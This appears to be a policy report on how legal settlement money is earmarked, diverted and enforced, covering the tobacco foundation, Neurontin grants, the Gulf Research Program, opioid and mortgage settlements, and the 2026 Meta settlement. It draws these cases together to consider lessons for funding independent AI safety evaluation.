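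None of the advertisements met either definition. The young people in them sounded friendly or helpful, and Lorillard did not dispute the facts they presented. For instance, it did not deny that the documents in "Shredder" existed. The caller in "Dog Walker" never claimed that cigarettes contained dog urine.

The foundation came closest to losing over its website, which had invited visitors to fill in the blanks in an insulting email and send it to tobacco company employees. The lower court found that these emails were personal attacks but too minor to justify a remedy. Lorillard had blocked them for under $1,000, and the foundation had removed the feature. The Supreme Court left the lower court's decision in place.

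The court agreed with Lorillard on one point, holding that the states had bound the foundation to the settlement when they created it, so the companies could sue it for breaking the terms. A payer with that right can harm the foundation even if it loses in court. The dispute lasted more than four years, and according to Adweek, the foundation said it had "threatened to close the foundation's doors". Chief Marketer's *‘Truth’ Campaign Wins Court Appeal* reported that the lawsuit and the loss of funding had both held the campaign back.

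Healton said the foundation checked the facts in its advertisements more carefully than Florida had, partly because it expected the companies to sue. The foundation's board also approved the advertisements. Its review probably made the campaign more accurate, but gave the directors a chance to remove anything risky.

The ruling is encouraging for a body that reports accurate but unwelcome facts, but less so for one that has to be blunt. The judges relied on the advertisements' friendly tone as well as their accuracy, and under their definition a true statement can be a personal attack. An evaluator that found a dangerous fault in an AI model might need to criticise the developer severely. If a settlement copied the tobacco wording, the developer could argue that such a report was a personal attack even if every finding was correct. Banning only knowingly false statements instead would protect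 the developer's reputation with less risk to the evaluator.

### Grants from the Neurontin settlement

In 2004, the drug company Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, agreed to pay $430 million to resolve federal and state cases over its promotion of the epilepsy drug Neurontin for unapproved uses. The attorneys general of all fifty states and the District of Columbia set aside about $21 million of the money for a Consumer and Prescriber Education Grant Program. The program's purpose closely matched the harm, because the company had misled doctors and the grants would give them better information.

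A committee of attorneys general ran the programme. The committee invited proposals and chose among them, so the states did not have to agree on recipients with the company during the settlement talks. One grant helped start PharmedOut, a Georgetown University project that teaches doctors how drug companies influence prescribing. The programme also supported Consumer Reports guides that compared the effectiveness and prices of common medicines.

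PharmedOut shows that a settlement can pay for sustained criticism of an industry without creating a new foundation. But the grants came from a fixed sum, so projects needed other money to continue.

Counting courses taught or guides printed shows only that the grantees were active. To find out whether the teaching worked, researchers would have to compare the prescriptions of doctors who took a course with those of similar doctors who did not. This would be easier than evaluating a national television campaign, because a grantee can teach one group of doctors a year before another and compare the two groups' prescriptions during that year.

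### Thirty years of research after an oil spill

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed eleven workers and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that lasted for months. BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, later pleaded guilty to federal crimes. Their plea agreements directed $350 million from BP and $150 million from Transocean to the National Academy of Sciences, a private nonprofit that advises the government. The academy used the $500 million to start the Gulf Research Program in 2013. Soon after the spill began, BP had also voluntarily promised a separate $500 million for Gulf research.

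The Gulf Research Program has thirty years to spend $500 million on offshore safety, human health and the environment. Divided evenly, that is less than $17 million a year before investment returns, far below what the tobacco foundation spent on advertising. But the long timeline lets the programme commit to research that takes a decade, and its income does not depend on how well BP is doing or whether the company likes the results. The fixed end date also makes the fund less likely to outlive its purpose.

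The academy is part of the National Academies, which already had staff and procedures for expert review when the money arrived, whereas the tobacco foundation had to hire staff and develop procedures of its own. The drawback of using an established institution is that prosecutors and defendants choose it in private negotiations, so other organisations cannot compete for the role.

The programme can easily count its grants, fellowships and reports, but it is much harder to tell whether it has made drilling safer. Disasters on the scale of Deepwater Horizon are so rare that several years without one prove very little. Funders of AI safety evaluation would face the same difficulty if they judged that work by whether a catastrophe had occurred.

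### How the three compare

| Body | Settlement money | Duration | Who chooses the projects | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Legacy Foundation | About $1.3 billion for public education and $250 million for general work | Education payments for five years, general payments for ten | An independent board of state officials and health experts | Effect: 22 percent of the decline in teenage smoking from 2000 to 2002 |
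| Neurontin grant programme | About $21 million | Until the grants ran out | A committee of attorneys general | Mostly activity, such as courses and guides |
| Gulf Research Program | $500 million | Thirty years | The National Academies | Mostly activity, such as grants and reports |

The tobacco foundation's results are better known partly because it had more money than the others. It also aimed to change one behaviour, which a national survey had been tracking since the 1970s, and it planned its evaluation from the start. It paid outside contractors close to $21 million for that evaluation, about as much as the Neurontin programme had for all its grants.

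An AI evaluation fund would probably lack such a convenient measure. It could count the models its grantees tested, but a developer might ignore every report. It would learn more by recording which faults the evaluators found that the developer had missed, and whether the developer fixed them before release.

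## Why does earmarked settlement money often end up elsewhere?

In March 2019, Oklahoma settled its lawsuit against Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, for $270 million. Attorney General Mike Hunter agreed that almost three-quarters of the settlement's value would support addiction research and treatment at Oklahoma State University. Six years later, the university's centre reported using about 14 percent of its share, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma pulls back curtain on opioid settlement money* (2025).

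California spent its earmarked money much faster, but on things it wasn't meant for. The state received about $410 million from a 2012 settlement over mortgage abuses, and its attorney general reserved most of the money for homeowners and consumer protection. The state was short of revenue after the recession and used $331 million to reimburse itself for bills it had already paid. Three nonprofits spent five years in court getting the money back.

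### Oklahoma's attorney general bypasses the legislature

Purdue agreed to pay $102.5 million at once to a new foundation supporting the university's Center for Wellness and Recovery. Members of the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, would add $15 million a year for five years, and the foundation would also receive addiction medicines worth $20 million. Cities and counties would get $12.5 million, and about $60 million would cover the lawsuit's costs, according to the Oklahoma Attorney General's *May 28 trial against other defendants still on track*.

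Hunter, a graduate of the university, told the news site NonDoc that Purdue was threatening bankruptcy and would not agree to a payment that the legislature could spend. Many other states were suing Purdue, and the company wanted terms that set Oklahoma apart so that the deal would not become a precedent. Hunter said his choice was between this settlement and "$0". If his account is right, the earmark served Purdue's interests as well as the state's.

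Legislators in both parties objected. Oklahoma law required the attorney general to pay into the treasury "all monies received by the Attorney General belonging to the state". Hunter answered that this money would go from Purdue to the foundation without passing through his office. Greg Treat, the leader of the state senate, was unconvinced and told News on 6 (2019) that "the plain letter of the law" required such money to go to the treasury.

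Few of the critics attacked the university itself. Representative Jason Dunnington said he would have had no problem with a university medical centre receiving the money, but he objected that an attorney general could now use the state's resources to sue a company and then send the proceeds wherever he liked. Terry O'Donnell, a representative and a lawyer, compared Hunter to an attorney who settles a case without telling his client. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Hunter apologised several times but said a court order had required him to keep the talks confidential.

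The legislature changed the law within two months. Its bill let the attorney general settle a case for the state only if the money was payable to the state, or to an agency named in the case, and went to the treasury first. Two budget committees approved it 28–0 and 19–0, NonDoc reported, and the governor signed it on 24 May (Oklahoma Legislature's *OK HB2751* (2019)).

The Purdue endowment stayed where Hunter had put it, but the new law affected the next settlement almost immediately. In June, Judge Thad Balkman declined to approve an $85 million deal with the drug maker Teva until both sides explained how the distribution complied with the law, according to News 9's *Oklahoma Judge Wants More Answers On $85M Opioid Settlement* (2019).

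### What became of the endowment

When Hunter announced the settlement, nobody had decided who would sit on the foundation's board. More than two years later, the university had received $132.5 million and spent none of it, according to The Frontier's *Most of the money Oklahoma secured from opioid companies has gone unspent*. The board had not yet formed the committee that would write its investment and spending policies. Officials blamed the pandemic and a claim from the federal government.

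That claim concerned Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The federal government pays much of its cost, so it can demand a share when a state recovers Medicaid spending from a company. In 2011, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld such a claim to part of West Virginia's earlier settlement with Purdue. In 2019, the federal Medicaid agency wrote to Oklahoma that it would seek some of the state's Purdue money too. Oklahoma and Purdue could not waive the federal government's rights by agreeing on a recipient. The university held off spending until about two years later, when the attorney general's office told it that the agency had dropped the matter.

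The centre also began working with Purdue, the company that had paid for it. In August 2019, Purdue agreed to give the centre access to experimental molecules and related data (Oklahoma State University, *OSU Medicine, Purdue Pharma announce research collaboration to fight opioid addiction*, 2019). Don Kyle, who had worked at Purdue for more than twenty years, moved to the centre to continue research on non-opioid painkillers that Purdue had shelved (Endpoints News, *How Purdue's $272M addiction payout funded a new home*). A non-addictive painkiller would be valuable, but developing one is a slower and less certain way to help Oklahomans than treating people who are already addicted.

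In September 2025, the foundation separated from the university under an agreement mediated by Gentner Drummond, attorney general since 2023. The university kept treatment and medical training, while the foundation kept research on painkillers, overdose drugs and clinical trials. Drummond said the split freed the university from the foundation's "divergent mission and objectives" (Oklahoma Attorney General's *National Center for Addiction Studies and Treatment spins off from OSU* (2025)). He did not say in the announcement how the remaining money would be divided.

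An endowment is supposed to last, so slow spending is not a failure in itself. Using 14 percent in six years, a little over 2 percent a year, would preserve the capital for a very long time. But Hunter had defended the deal as a way to deploy the money "immediately" and save lives. In 2023, while most of it was still unspent, opioid overdoses killed 810 people in the state, the most in any year of the crisis.

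Oklahoma's legislators did not clearly do better with the money they controlled. Later opioid settlements put more than $70.8 million into a treasury account that the state could use only to respond to the opioid crisis. Over two fiscal years, lawmakers gave about $57.9 million of it to seven agencies. The mental health department's spending on treatment services and courts fit that purpose well, but the prison system spent its roughly $3.1 million on inmates' general medical expenses, which fit poorly. KGOU reported that the appropriations covered shortfalls in several agencies' existing budgets.

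The legislature created a separate board in 2020 to distribute grants to local governments. At least five members resigned in 2023, and the board did not award its first grants, worth almost $12 million, until 2024. Drummond called it "candidly a do-nothing board". The board began paying grantees before it hired a firm to track what they achieved. Kelly Dunn, a board member, said people were suffering and it had not felt right to keep holding the money.

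### California uses homeowners' money to balance its budget

The 2012 National Mortgage Settlement resolved claims by the federal government and 49 states against the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments on home loans. It provided more than $20 billion in relief for homeowners and about $2.5 billion for the states. Each attorney general could decide how to use the state's share within the agreement's broad purposes.

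Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, assigned 10 percent as a civil penalty to a fund for enforcing the state's unfair competition law. She assigned the rest to a special fund for uses including relief for borrowers, fraud investigations, and grants to housing counsellors and legal aid groups. A federal court made the settlement, including her instructions, part of its consent judgments.

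The legislature created the special fund, but the same statute let the state's finance director use it to "offset General Fund expenditures" for three years. The special fund therefore repaid the general fund for other programmes. The director used $292.7 million for payments on housing bonds and most of the remainder for spending by the state's justice and fair housing departments. Grants to help homeowners affected by the foreclosure crisis received $10 million.

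The National Asian American Coalition, which provides housing counselling, and two other nonprofits sued in 2014. The California Court of Appeal's decision in *National Asian American Coalition v. Newsom* (2019) depended on when the state had paid the bills. Money from a housing fund still serves housing if it covers a housing bond payment the state owes this year. But if the general fund already made that payment last year, the transfer gives the state cash to spend on anything. The court found that $331,044,084 of the transfers had repaid the general fund in this way, contrary to Harris's instructions.

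It allowed the other $19.5 million, which covered current-year expenses, because the nonprofits had not proved that those expenses fell outside the instructions. This leaves a state considerable room to use an earmark for budget relief. Suppose a state already spends $5 million a year on AI oversight and receives $2 million from a settlement for the same purpose. If it cuts its own contribution to $3 million, every settlement dollar pays for AI oversight, but total spending stays at $5 million. An auditor who checked only the settlement account would find nothing wrong.

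### Who can enforce an earmark?

The homeowners whom the mortgage settlement was meant to help could not enforce it because courts regard them as "incidental beneficiaries", who may gain from an agreement but have no right to sue under it. The banks had no reason to complain, since they owed the same amount however California spent it. Harris could have objected, but an attorney general who objects must oppose the governor and legislature, who set her office's budget.

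The nonprofits avoided this obstacle by suing under state law instead of the consent judgment. The legislature had created a fund for particular purposes, and California lets members of the public sue when officials ignore a clear legal duty that the public has a strong interest in enforcing. The state warned that such suits would make future settlements harder to reach. The judges disagreed because the nonprofits were enforcing a limit on public spending, not the agreement with the banks. If the legislature had put the money straight into the general fund, the nonprofits would have had a much weaker case.

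Even then, it was unclear whether a court could order the state to repay. The trial judge agreed that the transfers were unlawful but thought he could not make the legislature appropriate money. He told the state to restore the fund when a suitable appropriation became available, which might never have happened. The Court of Appeal avoided this problem by treating the money as if it had never left the special fund. The legislature had already appropriated it there, so officials only had to transfer it back.

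After the Court of Appeal first ruled against the state in July 2018, the legislature passed a law "to abrogate the holding," declaring that the transfers had followed both the original statute and the settlement. Courthouse News reported that Governor Jerry Brown and the legislators feared another loss. The California Supreme Court sent the case back for the Court of Appeal to consider the new law, but the judges reached the same conclusion in 2019. They reasoned that a legislature can change a law but cannot decide for the courts what an earlier legislature's law had meant.

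The California Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal that July, according to Asian Journal. The state returned the full amount to the special fund the same year (California Legislature's *CA AB83*). Governor Gavin Newsom then proposed holding the money in a trust for housing-related legal aid and help for borrowers facing foreclosure, the California Budget & Policy Center reported. The current statute, as published by Counsel Stack, gives $300 million to the state's housing finance agency for counselling, legal services and mortgage assistance, and $31 million to legal aid for tenants.

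The nonprofits won, but the money came back seven years after the settlement, too late for people who had lost their homes in the meantime. The state had argued that its legislature could override an attorney general's settlement, even one that a federal court had entered as a judgment. The judges avoided deciding this by reading the statute as an attempt to carry out Harris's instructions. A legislature that openly rejected such instructions might have a better chance in court.

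### From tobacco money to opioid money

The 1998 tobacco settlement promised the states an estimated $206 billion over 25 years and placed few restrictions on how they spent it, according to Hall's *Meta settlement brings questions about where and how to use the money* (2026). The settlement funded an anti-smoking foundation separately. Dennis Scanlon, who studies health policy at Penn State University, told Hall that some of the states' money had paid for golf course sprinklers and subsidies to tobacco farmers. Cities and counties complained that they received nothing, although the harm had occurred in their communities.

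Much of this spending did not violate the settlement. Nevada's version let the governor and legislature decide how to use the money "through the normal appropriation process", with only a non-binding statement in favour of health care. The Reno News & Review reported that the state spent roughly 60 percent on health needs and 40 percent on college scholarships. Tobacco control could have received at most part of the 60 percent. Many people believed that the states had to spend the money on health, partly because attorneys general had given that impression.

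The opioid settlements were a response to the experience with tobacco. They brought state and local governments more than $50 billion and came with lists of permitted uses. More than 3,000 cities, counties and tribes had sued, and a state could collect its full amount only if its local governments dropped their lawsuits. This gave local governments bargaining power they had lacked in the tobacco case. In Pennsylvania, counties negotiated a 70 percent share, local governments that had sued received another 15 percent, and the state's drug and alcohol department got the remaining 15 percent.

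Despite the lists, states still disagree about what counts as a response to addiction. KFF Health News and the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health found that governments spent $61 million of opioid money on law enforcement in 2024, including cameras that read licence plates. Some states accept policing as a way to reduce the supply of drugs, while Pennsylvania, according to Scanlon, does not. The $61 million is small beside the $50 billion total, but it covers only one year, while the total covers many years of payments.

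Not all of the $61 million was necessarily misused, because a state's own rules may have allowed the spending. The figure also leaves out substitution, which is harder to see. If a county uses opioid money for an existing treatment clinic and moves the clinic's old budget to road repairs, the opioid money would still be counted as spending on treatment. Detecting the substitution requires a record of what the county spent before the settlement.

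### A new attorney general inherits a grant

Earmarks often outlast the terms of the officials who negotiate them. In 2014, Nevada's attorney general, Catherine Cortez Masto, announced that Pfizer had agreed to donate $8 million to women's health programmes at the state's medical school and a public hospital. The purpose matched the alleged harm, since the state had accused Pfizer of unlawfully promoting hormone drugs for use after menopause.

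Three years later, Cortez Masto's successor, Adam Laxalt, announced that he had "allocated" $1.2 million from a Pfizer settlement to the medical school for a new obstetrics and gynaecology department. It was part of $3.8 million the school would receive over five years. The Reno News & Review suspected that the money came from Cortez Masto's case, but the amounts differed and Laxalt's office did not supply the settlement document.

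Maggie Carlton, who led the state assembly's budget committee, asked her staff to investigate and said that Laxalt's office found it "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". Nevada's constitution bars anyone from drawing money from the treasury without an appropriation. Two former attorneys general told the newspaper that settlement money normally went through the legislature, although the terms of some settlements might affect the distribution. Laxalt was either taking credit for a grant that legislators had already approved in an earlier budget or leaving them to choose between approving his promise and taking money away from a medical school.

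The grant appears to have stayed close to its original purpose. But when neither the public nor the budget committee chair can readily tell which settlement a grant comes from, a later attorney general could change its purpose without many people noticing.

### Why legislators think they should decide

The case for letting legislators choose between competing needs is strongest when money is short. California's revenue had collapsed during the mortgage crisis, and its leaders could argue that paying for housing bonds helped residents too. Cutting schools or health care instead would have hurt some of the same struggling families.

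Settlement money can also go to a poorly chosen recipient. Mark McBride, an Oklahoma representative, thought the Purdue money should have gone to cities and counties, which were dealing with addiction directly. Two years later the university had still spent nothing, and his view looked reasonable. An open budget debate would at least have let him make his case before the state committed the money.

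This argument is less persuasive once a state has accepted money on stated terms. California could have negotiated for unrestricted funds or passed a law that openly rejected Harris's plan. Instead, it created a fund following her instructions and then used most of the money for something else. Voters who read the settlement would have believed that homeowners were getting help, and would have learned otherwise from the budget only if they knew about the offsets.

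Hunter's dispute is harder to judge because he said that Purdue would not have paid the legislature at all. If that was true, the legislature could not have spent the money on better things. But an official can make the same claim in every negotiation, and it is hard to check because the talks are confidential. Oklahoma's new law keeps attorneys general from choosing recipients on their own, even though the state may occasionally lose a settlement as a result.

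### Terms that helped earmarks last

The deciding factor in California was a separate account with a purpose written into state law, which gave the nonprofits a legal restriction to enforce. Oklahoma has since adopted a similar protection for the Purdue money reserved for local governments. The Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Opioid Abatement Revolving Fund* (2022) requires officials to keep that money apart from other opioid money in the treasury.

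A separate account does not prevent settlement money from replacing existing spending, so the terms also need to protect that spending. California's statute provides that three-quarters of the $31 million for tenants' legal aid "shall not supplant existing resources". Groups competing for the other quarter must show that they will help tenants whom they would not otherwise serve. The state can check that condition by comparing a group's caseload before and after the grant. The $300 million for the housing agency has no such condition, although the statute limits administrative costs to 5 percent of both amounts.

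Paying the recipient directly kept Oklahoma's endowment out of the state budget. However, the foundation received its money before it had a spending policy and while the federal claim was still unresolved. A settlement could avoid some of the resulting delay by naming the board, setting a date for the first grants and settling any federal claim before the company pays. It could also require regular public reports, which would show early whether the recipient was using the money.

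The most durable arrangement in these states is probably Oklahoma's tobacco trust, which voters wrote into the state constitution in 2000, so legislators cannot abolish it with an ordinary budget bill. The state had received more than $1 billion from the tobacco settlement by 2019, and the trust described its work as treating and preventing tobacco use (News on 6's *Purdue Pharma Settlement Different Than Big Tobacco Lawsuit, AG Says* (2019)). In December 2025, it awarded $30 million towards expanding a hospital in Tulsa, according to Oklahoma State University's *OSU Medical Center receives historic $30M TSET Legacy Grant* (2025). The hospital will no doubt treat people with smoking-related diseases, but it will also treat other patients. Constitutional protection can preserve a fund for decades, but its trustees can still spend the money on general needs unless the fund's purpose is narrow.

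## How do the states divide the 2026 Meta settlement?

Each state receives its own share of the Meta settlement and may spend it on "any lawful purpose". Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay the states up to $17.1 billion over ten years to settle their claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram in ways that harmed children. The consent judgment lists possible uses, from crisis lines to further lawsuits, but does not mention research or independent evaluation among them.

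In October, attorneys general and legislators were still arguing over who would decide how to spend the money. Louisiana's attorney general has mentioned research as a possible use but has not committed any money to it. The main outside check on Meta will be an auditor the company pays directly.

### How much does Meta have to pay?

The settlement came in the second week of a trial involving California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment on 26 August, the same day the parties asked her to, PPC Land reports in *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Class members could object to the Buzz settlement, but the public had no comparable chance to object to this one. Thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals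 and school districts can continue, as EPIC notes in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

Meta must pay about $12.19 billion whatever its competitors do, according to KPEL's *Louisiana Is Getting $180 Million From Meta*. The remaining $4.9 billion or so depends on what those competitors do. Spread evenly over ten years, the guaranteed amount would give the states a total of about $1.2 billion a year. The judgment also provides for a $75 million cost fund.

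Meta (2026) puts the total higher, at about $18 billion, with $12.7 billion guaranteed. Its figures probably include separate payments over the sharing of Facebook users' data with outside companies such as the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. Louisiana expects $7.6 million from those payments in addition to its main share.

Before Meta releases the contingent money, YouTube and TikTok would have to limit teenagers to one hour a day, block overnight use and check users' ages. Each would also have to pay an amount matching Meta's contingent payment. Half of the contingent money depends on each company, so an agreement with only one would apparently release half. News reports in Louisiana and Pennsylvania also name Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as a company that would have to agree.

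A state cannot safely plan a budget around this money, because the companies that control its release have not signed the settlement. The tobacco foundation lost most of its income under a condition that also depended on outside companies. The states have some influence, since they may spend Meta's early payments on further litigation and could use them to sue TikTok. A settlement with TikTok might bring in its payment as well as part of Meta's.

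Meta has mixed interests in whether its competitors agree. It would owe about $5 billion more if they did, but until they do, teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead. Meta has publicly urged both competitors to join.

### Why does the judgment call half the money restitution?

The judgment labels at least half of the payment as restitution and remediation, which matters mainly for Meta's taxes. The money still goes to the states, which do not have to pass any of it on to teenagers or their parents.

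Under section 162(f) of the Internal Revenue Code, a company generally cannot deduct money it pays to a government over a violation of the law. Restitution and remediation are exceptions, but the settlement or court order must identify the payment as one of these, and the company must show that the payment served that purpose. Money that reimburses a government for its investigation or lawsuit does not qualify.

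Deducting half of the guaranteed $12.19 billion, or about $6.1 billion, would save Meta almost $1.3 billion at the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent. The U.S. Treasury would collect that much less, so federal taxpayers would in effect bear about a tenth of the guaranteed payment.

The "remediation" label gives the states little guidance on how to spend the money. Liz Murrill, Louisiana's attorney general, called remediation "a pretty broad term" and said the money should go first to enforcement. If a state used its share to cover a budget shortfall, the tax authorities might question whether the payment had remedied anything. Meta would bear that risk, because the state would keep the money either way.

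### What can the states buy?

The suggested uses include crisis hotlines, after-school and summer activities, phone-free programmes, public health advertising and a digital wellness education fund. States may also use the money to investigate or sue other social media companies. *Meta settlement to fund states' consumer protection efforts* (Hughes, 2026) reported that most of the money would go to the states' consumer protection funds, while some states directed their share to mental health and media literacy.

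These are only examples, and a state could still fund research if its own law allowed it. But no term of the judgment reserves money for research, and a state that hired more investigators instead would be following the judgment just as closely.

In 2022, Google agreed to pay $85 million to settle the Arizona attorney general's lawsuit over location tracking, which was separate from the private class action over Google's Location History. The settlement earmarked some of the money for education and training. An earmark reduces flexibility but sets a purpose that later officials can be held to. The Meta judgment keeps that flexibility, which has led the attorney general and the legislature in several states to argue over the money.

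### Who controls Pennsylvania's share?

Pennsylvania will receive between $516 million and $729 million, including money from the data-sharing claims. Under its terms, the payments go to the attorney general's office, which is to put them in an interest-bearing account called the Meta Settlement Fund. CBS News' *Questions remain around how Pennsylvania's part of Meta settlement will be handled* reported that the office may then direct the spending.

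Pennsylvania's fiscal code treats settlement money that an agency receives as "funds of the Commonwealth" and requires the agency to deposit it in the general fund, according to Times Leader's *Pa. is getting at least $516M from a Meta settlement*. The rule doesn't apply if the legislature or a court directs otherwise. Attorney General Dave Sunday could argue that a consent judgment signed by a federal judge is such a direction.

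Sunday's office had agreed to the terms before the judge saw them, which weakens this argument. If the judge's signature is enough, an attorney general can avoid the general fund by writing a separate account into any settlement that goes to court. Pennsylvania's constitution also requires legislators to approve the spending of public money, so Sunday might win control of the account and still need their permission to use it.

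His spokesman did not answer when Spotlight PA, a news organisation, asked whether the office could legally keep and spend the money. Joe Pittman, the Republican leader of the state senate, called the matter "a bit of an open question". Jordan Harris, a Democrat who chairs the appropriations committee in the state house, expected the legislature and the governor to take part in the decision.

Pennsylvania expects a structural deficit of about $5 billion this fiscal year. The guaranteed money averages around $52 million a year, roughly 1 percent of that deficit. Adding it to the general budget would barely reduce the deficit, but it could pay for a substantial programme on youth mental health or several research centres.

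Representative Mandy Steele has proposed that a board of experts, legislators, the governor and the attorney general manage the money, because she thinks the sum is too big for one office. A board would take time to set up. Pennsylvania's legislature needed about two years to agree on a special fund for its opioid money, and the first Meta payment is due on 15 January 2027.

### Arizona's candidates disagree about the same fund

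Arizona's share is $223 million, according to *Meta owes Arizona $223 million for harming teen mental health*. Attorney General Kris Mayes, a Democrat, wants to spend much of it on mental health counselling in public schools. Warren Petersen, the Republican president of the state senate, says that she "does not get to unilaterally decide" and that the money should also help young people outside public schools.

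State law partly supports each of them. The attorney general administers restitution for consumers. Other settlement money goes into a separate fund unless a court order specifically earmarks it. Mayes may use that fund to address violations of consumer protection law, but she must first submit a spending plan to a legislative budget committee. Spending above $4 million a year also needs an appropriation.

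If Meta paid Arizona in equal instalments, the state would receive about $22 million a year. Mayes could spend $4 million of it after submitting her plan, and the legislature would control the rest. She might claim more by arguing that half of the payment counts as restitution, but that would be hard to argue because the judgment does not reserve the money for identifiable consumers.

Arizona's attorney general would have been in a stronger position if a court had earmarked the money for school counselling, because the separate fund takes only money that a court has not earmarked. The broad wording may therefore leave her with less freedom, even though it seemed to give attorneys general more.

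Petersen is also running against Mayes in November's election for attorney general. If he wins, he will run the office whose spending power he now wants to limit. His view of the law may be sincere, but because the office is contested, a research group would be unwise to rely on one candidate's promise of a grant.

### Other states wait for their legislatures

The table shows what officials in six states had reported or proposed by mid-October 2026.

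| State | Reported share | Who decides | Proposed uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | $223 million | The attorney general and legislature disagree | School counselling or wider youth mental health services |
| Kentucky | $358 million | A new state commission, if the legislature creates it | Grants for youth development |
| Louisiana | $181 million, plus about $67 million contingent | Probably the attorney general | Enforcement, education, treatment and research |
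| Minnesota | $200 million | The legislature must act first | Possibly youth mental health programmes |
| Pennsylvania | $516 million to $729 million | Unresolved | Uses on the judgment's list |
| Wyoming | $13 million | Possibly the legislature | Undecided in late August |

Kentucky and Louisiana have similar populations, but Kentucky's reported share is well above Louisiana's maximum of about $248 million. Kentucky was one of the four states at trial, which may explain some of the difference.

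Representative Kimberly Moser plans to reintroduce a bill in 2027 that would put Kentucky's money in a trust fund, according to WKMS's *Kentucky is getting major money from Meta settlement* (2026). A state commission would make grants to communities, which would have to apply and show good results. The bill passed the state house in 2026 but not the senate. Moser blamed timing, saying many colleagues had not been following the lawsuits.

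The requirement to show results would be useful if applicants had to measure them in the same way. If one town counted the teenagers who attend its sports club and another surveyed how much its teenagers sleep, the commission could not tell which programme had helped more. The commission could set aside a small part of the fund for outside researchers to compare the programmes, and other states could use the findings to decide what to copy.

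Van Oot (2026) reported in *How Minnesota could spend its $200 million Meta settlement* that Minnesota lawmakers must act before the settlement can fund youth mental health programmes. This fits the state's general rule that settlement money goes to the treasury unless the legislature has made an exception. Wyoming's much smaller share may also depend on legislators, according to Klingsporn (2026) in *Legislature could determine the fate of Wyoming’s $13M in Meta settlement funds*.

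The general rules on settlement money in New York and California would normally give their legislatures a say as well.

Louisiana's Murrill has the most freedom of the officials in the table. Her office handled the lawsuit itself and is expected to keep control of the money. She has suggested a centre where police agencies would share information about people who prey on children online, but has not said how much it would cost. Her plans include research only in a category that also covers mental health treatment, so she could spend the whole category on clinics.

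Louisiana's record with opioid money is a reason to ask for more detail. In May 2025, the state's legislative auditor could confirm that local governments had spent only about $8.6 million of the $98.5 million distributed to them. Nobody was specifically assigned to enforce the spending rules. Sill (2026) called for public tracking in *States must publicly track and show how they spend Meta’s settlement money*, a commentary for the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. Tracking would be especially useful under the Meta judgment because states can spend the money on almost any purpose, and the public needs to see their choices to judge them.

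### Why has research attracted so little money?

Dividing the settlement by state gives each state less reason to fund research. If Louisiana paid for a good study of how overnight limits affect teenagers' sleep, Kentucky could use the findings for free. Louisiana would bear the whole cost but receive only a small part of the benefit. School counselling doesn't have this problem, because nearly all of its benefit stays in the state that pays for it.

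Earlier multistate settlements dealt with this by putting some money into a shared programme, such as the tobacco foundation or the Neurontin grants. The Meta states could have done the same at little cost to any of them. One percent of the guaranteed payments would provide about $12 million a year for a decade, not far below what the Gulf Research Program can spend from its original capital. States could still pool part of their shares voluntarily, but each legislature or attorney general that controls the money would have to agree.

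Calvert defends the settlement's gaps in general terms, arguing that both sides in a settlement compromise and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied. This explains why Meta did not accept every limit its critics wanted. It explains the lack of a research earmark less well, because Meta would have owed the same total with or without one. Meta may still have had a reason to resist an earmark, since individuals and school districts are still suing it and their lawyers could use any new evidence of harm.

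### Who pays the auditor, and who reads the reports?

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) defends the deal mainly by citing changes Meta must make to its products within months. For example, teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and the apps will block most uses between midnight and 6 a.m. An independent auditor will test whether Meta follows the terms.

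Meta and the states choose the auditor jointly, and Meta pays it directly. The full reports are confidential, and the public can read only executive summaries. The states can therefore act on detailed findings, but parents and outside researchers may be unable to check the evidence behind them.

Because Meta itself pays the auditor, the audit does not depend on a legislature's budget or on how any state uses its share. New York joined the settlement despite the state's ban on directing a company's payment, which suggests that its attorney general saw the audit as a cost of complying. A frontier AI settlement that required outside testing could try the same approach.

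Meta says the audits will take place every year for five years, which is also the length of its initial commitment to the daily limit and the overnight block. Most of the other terms last ten years, so the states will need another way to check Meta's compliance in the last five.

The auditor's job is also narrower than research. The auditor can establish whether Instagram locks a fifteen-year-old out at midnight, but not whether she sleeps better as a result or switches to another app. Because the auditor tests compliance with the settlement's terms, it has no reason to examine practices that the terms allow, though EPIC argued that the settlement leaves more to be done about the data practices behind the harm.

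### Meta's promised research foundation

Meta also announced that the agreement would establish an independent foundation for social media research. The company would give the foundation data from users who had consented, so that researchers could study teenagers' well-being. Their research could address the questions that an audit leaves open.

The consent judgment does not seem to include the foundation. It may be in the related settlement agreement that the parties filed the same day. If it is in neither document, the states could not return to court to enforce the promise. In its announcement, Meta also gave no budget for the foundation and did not say who would appoint its directors or choose its researchers.

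The consent requirement protects users' privacy, but it could distort the findings. Teenagers who hide their accounts from their parents may be less likely to consent, and they may also be among the heaviest users. Researchers could correct some of this distortion if Meta gave them basic, anonymous figures about everyone who declined.

The foundation would still depend on Meta for data, whoever funds it. Researchers can survey teenagers without Meta's help, as the tobacco foundation did, but only Meta has the full record of what its systems showed those teenagers.

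## How much could frontier AI settlements bring in, and where would the law send it?

A developer that broke California's SB 53 five times would owe at most $5 million, and the statute reserves none of that money for AI safety work. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois allow higher penalties for repeat violations, but neither takes effect until January 2027. An attorney general could seek much more by adding consumer protection claims, under which a court can count thousands of separate violations. In California, however, the state's share of those penalties must fund consumer protection enforcement.

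Annual fees on developers would provide steadier income than penalties. But the fees in the New York and Illinois laws cover only the cost of administering those laws. In February 2026, a Californian withdrew their proposal for a larger levy.

### Caps of $1 million and $3 million

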